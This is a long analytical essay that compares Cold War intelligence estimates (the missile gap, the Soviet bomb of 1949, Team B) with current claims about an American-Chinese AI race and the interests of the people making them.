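Very few Americans ever saw an NIE. What they knew came from Soviet statements, leaks, and politicians who had seen part of the evidence.

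The Gaither Report was the first important leak. Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer and the chairman of RAND, to study civil defence, but it widened its study to the whole nuclear balance. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the committee warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack against which the American bomber force would be almost defenceless. The report was secret, but newspapers had its main conclusions by December, and Symington led the calls for its release. The committee had no separate source of information about Soviet missiles and relied on the same estimates, though to the public its report looked like independent confirmation of the danger.

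After the 1958 NIE, when the forecasts were at their highest, the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, and RAND got its numbers from the Air Force. Its analysts therefore missed the lower forecasts and the Army and Navy dissents that began with the 1959 NIE. They tried to be cautious by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but did not know that Army and Navy intelligence expected 50. In January 1959, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that too few American bombers might survive a surprise attack to retaliate. He insisted that the argument did not depend on who had more missiles. That was correct as a point of strategy, but the argument's urgency depended on the Soviet Union soon having many.

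Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. Soviet statements had exaggerated the missile programme since January 1957, and by early 1959 he was claiming mass production. He is also supposed to have said that the missiles were coming off the line like sausages. CIA analysts had some reason to believe the production claim, because the plant at Kuybyshev seemed to have joined the programme shortly before he made it. In late 1958 he had given the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Germany, and the boasts made this threat more serious by suggesting a Soviet lead in missiles.

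Soviet secrecy made the bluff possible. The Soviets moved missile equipment at night, rerouted foreigners who might see it, and gave soldiers at missile bases false addresses for their telegrams so that nobody could work out where they were. Such secrecy can hide either a large force or the lack of one, and the Air Force assumed it was hiding a large force.

American newspapers exaggerated the gap further. In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963 against 130 American ones. His Soviet figure was nearly twice the highest forecast in the NIE four months later, the Air Force's estimate of 800 for 1963, including spares. In the Department of Defense's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a veteran of American signals intelligence recalled that numerous press reports in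 1960 credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none.

The administration replied that the number of missiles was the wrong measure. TIME's *What About the Missile Gap?* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the United States could already "destroy everything", mostly with bombers. This was true, but it did not address the fear that a surprise attack would catch the bombers on the ground. The U-2 photographs, though incomplete, would have been the best answer, but Eisenhower would not reveal them.

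### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, was using the phrase "missile gap" by August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Historians disagree about whether he believed the gap existed. According to some accounts, he learned the truth from official briefings in the summer of 1960 but kept making the charge because it worked. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, later said that Kennedy had received the Air Force's inflated numbers through Symington and did not know they were misleading.

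The declassified estimates rule out the simplest version of the accusation against Kennedy, that he had been told there was no missile gap. In August 1958 an official forecast put the Soviet force at 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962, so Kennedy's claims then roughly matched the agencies' own. In the summer of 1960 Eisenhower arranged for the Joint Chiefs, Strategic Air Command and Dulles to brief Kennedy and his running mate, Johnson, but the agencies did not know then that the gap was false. Dulles's own preferred estimate in August 1960 was 150 Soviet missiles by the following summer, which would still have meant a large gap.

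Briefers could have told Kennedy that the agencies disagreed by a factor of four and had not found one operational launch site. Johnson knew of a disagreement because Dulles had described the Air Force's dissent to his committee in January. Kennedy probably believed in the gap at first. By the autumn of 1960 he had good reason to know that it was contested, but he kept campaigning as if it were not. After the election, Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told him that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy swore, reportedly more in anger than in relief. His reaction suggests that he had not been sure, though he might also have sworn because he had been caught out.

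### What a partial search can prove

The U-2 had found no missile sites outside the test ranges, but the Air Force could reasonably argue that this proved little, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the Soviet Union had about 160 missiles, close to the CIA's forecast for mid-1961, in complexes of eight launchers. That makes 20 complexes. Suppose they were scattered at random over the area where ICBMs could be, and that cameras had covered a share *c* of that area. The chance of missing any one complex is 1 − *c*, and the chance of missing all *N* of them is

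(1 − *c*)^*N*.

If the photographs cover a tenth of the area, the chance that they miss all 20 complexes is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12 percent. An analyst who first thought 20 complexes nine times as likely as none would think the two about equally likely after seeing none in the photographs. If the photographs cover half the area, the chance falls to about one in a million, and seeing none should persuade almost any analyst that a force of that size does not exist, whatever they believed before.

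How much partial coverage can show also depends on the number of sites. If there is only one, a search of half the area has an even chance of missing it. Analysts can therefore rule out a large force with much less coverage than they need to distinguish no sites from one or two.

Analysts sent the cameras along railways, because an R-7 could hardly travel any other way, and to places they already suspected. This targeting should have made each photograph worth more than the formula for a random search allows. But clouds could hide whole regions, and Soviet planners put sites in forests. If all the sites lay in the half of the country that the cameras had missed, covering the other half would prove nothing, however many sites there were. Analysts could also fail to recognise a site they had photographed. If they spotted only half the complexes that appeared in their pictures, the chance of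 missing all 20 at half coverage would rise from one in a million to about one in three hundred. Finding none would then still be strong evidence, though much weaker than it first looks.

The U-2 shot down on 1 May 1960 had been sent to fill gaps in photographic coverage of the Soviet Union. Its targets included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile complexes in the north, and both turned out to be real. After the shootdown, the United States had no overhead photography of the Soviet interior for more than three months.

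### Corona and the end of the gap

Corona's first successful film, in August 1960, showed no ICBM deployment. The next useful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk, but the pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, and analysts did not firmly identify the site as an R-7 base until 1962.

After the new administration took office in January 1961, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, went through the satellite photographs themselves. In early February McNamara invited Pentagon reporters to his office for a background talk. By his own later account, he told them that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. The reporters filed the story immediately. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the episode as the Kennedy administration's first embarrassment, and the White House played down the remark because the president had just campaigned on the opposite claim.

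McNamara was right, but he reached his conclusion well before the intelligence agencies agreed on it. In March, according to a memorandum in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961), he was pressing the agencies to review all the evidence again and narrow their range. In June they still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missiles on launchers. They could not tell whether they had found so little evidence because the Soviet Union was hiding its sites well or because it had few of them.

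Several kinds of evidence came together that summer. Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel, had told his handlers in the spring that the great ICBM force was a hoax and practically did not exist, though he warned that the country would eventually have many missiles. Analysts were also piecing together what had happened at Tyuratam in October 1960, when an early SS-7 exploded and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces and many others. Once they knew that a better missile was on the way, they could see why Moscow might have skipped the R-7. They then identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs from June and July.

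Early in September General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, told the White House that the June figure was "probably too high", in a letter published by the Office of the Historian. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the agencies issued on 21 September and the Office also published, cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the area most likely to contain ICBMs. The lower figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps Plesetsk, and the higher one for complexes the agencies had missed. Allowing for missed complexes was sensible, because two of the five confirmed or possible ones, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places nobody had suspected. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers.

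The September NIE was also close in its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when there were 91. The agencies estimated how many complexes were under construction and how long each took to finish, which is much safer than starting from what a factory could make. Even so, their forecasts later in the 1960s were too low.

The intelligence agencies had always estimated shorter-range missiles more accurately than intercontinental ones. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers by mid-1961 for the two main Soviet medium-range missiles, and in September 1961, with photographs, they estimated 250 to 300. They had seen about two test firings a month of one of these missiles since 1955, so they did not have to guess whether the Soviet Union wanted it. The Soviet Union was deploying missiles in large numbers, but most could reach only Europe and other nearby regions. It had likewise built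 hundreds of medium-range Badger bombers but few long-range Bisons.

Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, reported the new figure within four days. Kennedy had already sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes by the time the government made its own announcement on 21 October 1961, in a speech by Gilpatric to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Gilpatric said that the forces the United States would have left after a Soviet surprise attack were at least as powerful as those the Soviet Union could use in the attack. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so solid that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. McNamara had let the news slip in February, but this time the administration chose its words carefully and meant them for Moscow as well. Khrushchev had renewed his pressure on Berlin that summer, and his imaginary missile force was useful only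 while he thought Washington believed in it.

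## The view that alarm about Chinese AI repeats the missile gap

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI but has warned against an erroneous "bomber-missile gap" assessment of it, in which the Pentagon misjudges its rival. He set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into use, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told a Senate forum that AI could come to rival the agrarian and industrial revolutions. By March 2026, according to CNAS's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026), he was a fellow at that Washington think tank and was discussing unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese.

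Belfield and Ruhl, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of "mistaken sprints", crash efforts to build a weapon before a rival who is not close to having it. They conceded that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm. In a longer essay, *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield wrote that he most feared well-meaning experts persuading the United States to sprint for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they believed China was doing the same. AGI means AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work.

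Belfield defined a sprint as spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year, when the wartime American atomic bomb programme took 0.4 percent of national income. He estimated that a sprint to AGI would cost about $84 billion a year. American companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By Belfield's measure a sprint may already be under way, though companies are paying for most of it and have commercial reasons to do so.

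Vagle has since applied the precedent to the dispute over the pace of AI development. The trade-press article *Do We Have an AI Gap?* answered Senator McCormick's warnings about China by inviting readers to replace "missiles" with "models".

These writers share an argument, though few set out all of it. Americans have to judge a secretive rival on poor evidence, and many who make or publicise the judgments gain from alarm. The alarm then justifies haste. Better evidence arrives only after the government has spent the money and made commitments that are hard to undo.

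### The race against a German atomic bomb

Belfield and Ruhl's other historical case is the American decision to build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, physicists who had fled Nazi Germany, urged President Roosevelt to start work on one. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and there seemed no reason they would not stay ahead. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941.

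In June 1942 Hitler decided against a sprint to build an atomic bomb. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds a third reason, that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans did not know about the decision and kept racing.

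Roosevelt approved the project eight months before Hitler's decision, so the Americans' fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start and later became unfounded without their noticing. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for the project on what they knew in 1942, but argue that better intelligence could have spared the effort. Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos for that reason, but very few others did, and the work continued.

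Something similar seems to have happened when Soviet leaders chose to build only a few R-7 missiles. In both cases the Americans were right that the rival had the scientists and factories, but missed its decision to use them for something else.

The German case supports less of the argument than the missile gap does, because Szilard and his colleagues had no budget to defend or product to sell. They feared Hitler with good reason, but still overestimated his programme. A country can therefore rush to outpace a rival by mistake even when nobody stands to profit from the alarm.

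Belfield and Ruhl also point out that the American sprint to build the bomb helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, build its own sooner, because Soviet spies stole the results. Chinese developers may now be able to exploit American work more cheaply and openly by distilling American models.

### Guessing what Beijing wants

When evidence is scarce, analysts tend to assume that the other side thinks as they do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) summarises how James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became Defense Secretary, explained the missile gap. He thought Americans had a "Pearl Harbor complex", a lasting fear of surprise attack that drove them to build bombers and ICBMs quickly. They assumed that Soviet leaders shared these priorities and had a command economy able to pay for them, so they concluded that the Soviet Union must be far ahead.

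Even before the bomber gap, estimates of Soviet capabilities from 1946 to 1952 rested on "worst cases", according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of an official history. Analysts usually set these worst cases eighteen months to two years in the future and moved the date later as time passed, so the danger was always about two years away.

Transformer argues that Americans are making Schlesinger's mistake about China. People in Washington and Silicon Valley see AGI as a finish line and assume that Beijing does too. But China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its priorities are economic growth and the problems of an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious phrase about exploring ways to develop general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's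 compute into one place, which a serious state project would probably require.

One episode closely fits the analogy. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. Transformer takes the story from the *New Yorker*, which quoted an official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

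The evidence about Beijing's plans is only partly reassuring, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Only the Soviet state could deploy ICBMs, so its decision not to build many kept the Soviet arsenal small. A Chinese company might reach the AI frontier by trying to sell a better product, even if Beijing never decided to pursue it.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. He said on a Lawfare podcast that Americans worry that China is catching up, while Chinese experts worry that their country is still behind and that the gap may be growing. Both could be exaggerating, and both could be partly right, since one side can narrow the gap in models while falling further behind in weapons that use them.

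"Ahead" is also easier to redefine in AI than it was with missiles. An article in the Daily Caller (2025) claimed that China was already "winning in the new-type platforms defining the AI era". Its examples were ByteDance in social media and the shopping companies Shein and Temu, none of which shows how good Chinese models are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called a Chinese lead a grave danger, and in *The Race to What?* Bauschard (2026) asks him which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Asking these questions does not require thinking China harmless, since Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

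### Haste, and the difficulty of correcting course

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) makes the case for speed that critics of the race have in mind, quoting Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that "we cannot slow down". Both men think AI differs from missiles because better AI helps to build the next generation of AI, so a country that falls behind may never recover. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in ICBMs, they argue, the United States could have caught up by building more.

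This makes the missile gap sound less frightening than it was. The Gaither committee feared a surprise attack on the American bomber force, and a country that loses its forces that way cannot catch up by building more missiles. People in the 1950s also believed they faced a brief danger that could do irreversible harm. Their mistake does not refute Brose, because AI, unlike missiles, may design better versions of itself. But he needs evidence about how fast that happens and how close China is, and the size of the possible loss is not evidence of either.

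A government that has adopted the idea of a race may stop examining it. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) found the phrase "AI arms race" on page five of a January 2026 directive from the Secretary of Defense, in a passage about making the parts of military systems quick to replace. Singh objects that the memo treats the race as a settled fact and bases procurement on it. She also argues that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, which is fair for unreleased models but not for open-weight ones.

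Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how a policy can produce evidence that lets both governments keep their existing views. American export controls led Nvidia to make weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those chips to train its R1 model, which performed well. American officials saw this as a loophole in the controls and a reason to tighten them. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls do not work and that China should rely on itself.

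The missile gap debate ended because satellite photographs made it hard to go on believing in hundreds of Soviet missiles. In the AI debate, by contrast, both sides can cite a new Chinese model as evidence, whether it is good or disappointing. Tests can correct a false claim about a particular model within days of its release, but there may be no similar way to correct a false belief about what China intends.

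### Who gained from alarm in the 1950s, and who gains now

The interests in the 1950s were fairly simple. The Air Force, contractors such as Convair, and the politicians Symington and Kennedy all gained from high estimates of Soviet forces. The Army, the Navy and Eisenhower, who was trying to hold down spending, gained from lower ones.

Military suppliers are the closest modern match. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying America "Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. American companies invest far more than Chinese ones, so he may have meant government or military spending. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and that Palantir,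 whose chief executive also says America must dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Technology companies have cited China most often to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and by 2019 The Intercept was complaining that Facebook and Google both used the threat this way. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

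American developers cannot push the argument as far as the Air Force did, because they are also selling their models to customers who could buy Chinese ones. In the Stanford FSI interview, policy staff from Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of a gap of six to nine months. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, estimated about seven. Another article in The Cipher Brief gives a gap of only two or three months. If American developers wanted to make China look as close as possible, they would probably have given a smaller figure. They seem to prefer describing a real lead that they could lose, especially if Washington does nothing about distillation.

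The industry is divided over selling chips to China. Nvidia wants to sell there and has called export controls "misguided". David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. That argument is stronger if China can manage without Nvidia. Anthropic, which supports the controls, is in a more awkward position, because its case depends on China being close enough to make the controls necessary but far enough behind to show that they work.

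Investors are divided too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. But Chinese progress in AI can also hurt investors. Liu and Widder recall that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, because DeepSeek's efficient model made investors doubt that developers would need so many chips.

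Chinese firms generally gain from appearing close to their American rivals. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek released its own models openly partly to recruit researchers, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access abroad, according to The Cipher Brief. None of them appears to have bluffed on Khrushchev's scale. DeepSeek estimated a smaller lag than Epoch did, but it admitted to being behind. The state news agency Xinhua, however, declared that DeepSeek's R1 had put China in the lead.

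Critics of the race have interests of their own. Anyone who wants slower AI development has a stronger case if China is far behind or is not racing. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded RAND and the Georgetown centre, which Transformer says influenced Biden's policy of containing China. The foundation's money has therefore supported people on both sides of this argument.

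| Who | What they stand to gain | Estimate their interest favours |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force and missile contractors, 1950s | Weapons budgets and orders | A large Soviet force |
| Army and Navy, 1950s | A bigger share of the same budget | A smaller Soviet force |
| Symington and Kennedy | A charge against the administration | A large Soviet force |
| Eisenhower administration | Lower spending and a defence of its record | A small Soviet force |
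| Khrushchev | Bargaining power over Berlin | A large Soviet force |
| Military AI suppliers and Pentagon AI offices | Contracts and budgets | China close or ahead |
| American AI developers | Light regulation, public support, customers | China behind but gaining |
| Nvidia | Sales in China | China able to manage without American chips |
| Supporters of chip controls | Keeping the controls | China close, but held back |
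| Chinese AI firms | Foreign customers and recruits | China close |
| Advocates of slower development | Room to slow down | China far behind or not racing |

### What a motive to exaggerate proves

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the best Chinese model is within three months of the best American one, and a military supplier then announces that it is. If the supplier would have said so regardless, the probability stays at 50 percent. If the supplier would say so 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, the probability rises to 60 percent. The announcement does not make the claim less likely in either case. For the same reason, DeepSeek's admission that it was behind is stronger evidence than a boast would have been,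 since the company had something to lose by making it.

Self-interest also explains less of the missile gap than the analogy suggests. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for the following summer was fifty times too high. It was four times the forecast of the Army and Navy, who had the opposite interest, but even their forecast was 12.5 times too high. The agencies did much better on medium-range missiles, for which they had good evidence, even though the same budgets were at stake. Self-interest seems to distort estimates most where evidence is thin. In AI, it probably affects estimates of unreleased models and Beijing's intentions more than estimates of open-weight models, which anyone can test.

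The test results do not easily fit a simple account of official threat inflation. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* relays a 2026 finding by Stanford researchers that China is rapidly closing the gap. The American government's tests have tended to show a larger American lead than public rankings do. An agency trying to frighten Congress would want to show a smaller one. It might instead want customers to choose American models, but then it would be inclined to overstate the American lead. Nor is everyone in Washington alarmed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Washington for assuming that the United States had the advantage.

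The more careful critics therefore do not call the Chinese challenge imaginary. POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter from a group that monitors Pentagon spending, describes China as a serious threat and says that the Soviet threat was real but that people with an interest in magnifying it did so. This position is easier to defend than calling the challenge a fiction, because Chinese developers have released capable models that anyone can examine.

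A list of false alarms also cannot show how often alarms are false, because writers looking for mistaken races will find them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) cites both the missile gap and the 1970s warnings of "Team B", an outside panel that challenged the intelligence agencies' view of the Soviet Union, as cases of Americans fearing an imaginary gap. Belfield adds a Soviet example. In the 1970s Moscow assumed that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme that President Nixon had shut down, and built the largest such programme in history, at least partly in response. *Are you really in a race?* also includes a case in which the United States underestimated its rival. It expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

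## The view that underestimating a rival is the greater danger

The bomber and missile gaps are a selected sample of American intelligence estimates, remembered because they became public quarrels. In the same years, the agencies underestimated how many of some other weapons the Soviets would deploy. From 1954 to early 1957 they expected the Soviet fleet of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many. In February 1960 they expected deployment of medium- and intermediate-range missiles to stop at 250 launchers, but it reached 709. Raymond Garthoff, who gives these figures in an essay published by the CIA, thinks American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and failed to see how much the others mattered to Moscow.

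People who worry most about underestimating a rival can accept that the bomber and missile gaps were imaginary and still argue that a country that studies only its false alarms will expect the next alarm to be false too.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946 the intelligence organisation that soon became the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how further work made the estimate worse. By July 1948 analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which set out their reasoning, described mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible". The analysts repeated these dates in a report circulated on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. According to the National Security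 Archive, which publishes declassified documents, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

According to *JOE-1* (2009), an account of how the Americans detected the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the agency had not been taken by surprise, since its estimate was off by only a "few months". The error was about ten months even when measured from mid-1950, and nearly four years when measured from the date the analysts thought most probable.

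Analysts predicted the late date largely because they concluded that the Soviet programme was short of uranium ore and the equipment to process it. The Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, the United States and Britain had taken control of the main foreign sources, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. Analysts also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they calculated that, in the worst case, Soviet scientists would match the American pace and have a bomb in January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviet Union had one four months before that. Its scientists had help from spies and from German specialists, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work.

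There was good evidence of faster progress. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. CIA analysts saw that this conflicted with their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, but they trusted the estimate, which came from prewar geological surveys. In fact, the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

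Ten years later, analysts used the capacity of Soviet factories to predict hundreds of missiles that nobody had seen. The errors went in opposite directions, but in both cases the analysts gave more weight to an indirect argument about what the Soviet Union could do than to direct signs of what it was doing.

The CIA soon began to overestimate the Soviet arsenal instead. In August 1950 it credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that could be used against the United States, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons. Embarrassment over 1949 was probably not the only reason for the high estimate, since the Korean War had begun in June. Even after the experience of 1949, the Soviet test of a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 came as a surprise. It took place nine months after the first American test, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes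 the timing as a second shock.

### The missile build-up of the 1960s

After satellite evidence disproved the missile gap, the agencies could count Soviet ICBM launchers accurately and forecast their number well for a year or two ahead, but their longer forecasts were much too low, as the figures in Garthoff's essay show.

| Forecast made | For | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
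| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to deter an attack, and that a few hundred well-protected missiles would do that. Garthoff finds this reasoning hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

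Albert Wohlstetter, the former RAND analyst, turned this record into a general argument. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he attacked the common belief that Washington regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), he checked the long-range forecasts that Secretaries of Defense had given Congress each year from 1962 to 1972 against the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union actually had. There were 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

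Some analysts, including Michael Nacht, accepted that the forecasts had been low but thought they had improved. Wohlstetter replied that they were measuring improvement in the wrong way. Let *K* be the launchers already finished or under construction when someone makes a forecast, *P* the total predicted for a later date, and *A* the actual total on that date. The ratio *P*/*A* gives the forecaster credit for *K*, which is already known. A fairer test looks only at the additions:

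(*P* − *K*) / (*A* − *K*).

His example is a forecaster who predicts every year that the rival will add 10 launchers, while the rival adds 100. At the start of the tenth year there are 900 launchers, so the forecaster predicts 910 and the true figure is 1,000. *P*/*A* has risen from 0.10 in the first year to 0.91, which looks like progress, but the forecaster has still predicted only a tenth of the additions. Wohlstetter compared predicted with actual additions for the ICBM forecasts made from 1962 to 1969. The median ratio was 0.34, and the forecasts were getting worse, with the ratio falling by about eight percentage points a year.

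Wohlstetter thought the missile gap was partly to blame for the later underestimates, because the agencies were overcorrecting for an embarrassing mistake. In January 1964 Defense Secretary McNamara reminded Congress that past estimates had been too high, then gave a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint was 120 launchers too low. By that autumn even the Air Force's highest figures for the more distant years were below what the Soviet Union later built. But embarrassment does not explain why the errors continued for so long, and Wohlstetter also blamed the American assumption that a small deterrent would satisfy Moscow.

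A critic writing for the Arms Control Association accuses Wohlstetter of inflating Soviet strength and playing down American strength. The criticism has some merit, because the count of launchers left out an important American advantage. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and began to put several warheads on each missile instead. By Garthoff's figures, it still led in 1980, with 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Wohlstetter objected that counting warheads treats very large and very small ones as equal, but counting launchers also treats unlike weapons as equal.

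Wohlstetter's sample was also selective, since it began in 1962, just after the largest overestimates, and covered only offensive weapons. It therefore left out the agencies' forecast in the late 1960s that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. A treaty later limited it to 100. Wohlstetter refuted the claim that Washington always overestimated, but his figures do not show that it usually underestimated.

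### Team B

In the 1976 essay, Wohlstetter wrote that it would be unfortunate to "swing from understatement to the opposite extreme". That same year, a panel of outside experts more or less went to that extreme.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens, believed the NIEs were understating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a competing analysis to President Ford. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions, and the committee considered them useful. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B.

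The third panel had a one-sided task, which Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the NIEs indicated. The organisers deliberately chose members known to take "a more somber view" of the threat. Ambiguous evidence will usually support a good case for several conclusions, but nobody set up a panel to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker or more cautious than the NIEs indicated. The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the result.

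Team B's main criticism was that the estimators engaged in "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would. This was at least partly fair to say of the 1960s forecasts, but the team replaced that assumption with an equally sweeping one. It inferred from Soviet military doctrine and conduct that Moscow believed it could fight and win a nuclear war and was working towards world domination. Soviet war plans were indeed offensive, but that is compatible with Soviet leaders wanting very much to avoid a war. The team did not distinguish how they planned to fight a war from whether they wanted one.

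Team B also treated missing evidence as a bad sign. Navies mostly hunt submarines by sound, and the team worried that the Soviet Union might be developing another way to find them. Garthoff writes that the team found the lack of intelligence about such a system ominous rather than reassuring. Air Force officers had argued similarly in 1960, when they claimed that Soviet missiles hadn't been found because they were hidden in barns and monasteries.

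Failing to find evidence of a secret programme cannot make the programme more likely. As with the search for missile sites, an empty result lowers the probability if the search could have succeeded and leaves it unchanged if it could not. Team B could reasonably complain that its search was poor, since the US Navy would not give it the relevant data, but a poor search only justifies keeping the original probability.

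Later evidence contradicted most of the team's specific claims. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. It criticised the NIE for predicting that the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would remain a small programme, but according to Garthoff the Soviet Union deployed none. It expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared and overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles. It also saw no sign that the civilian economy was restraining military spending, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of that spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

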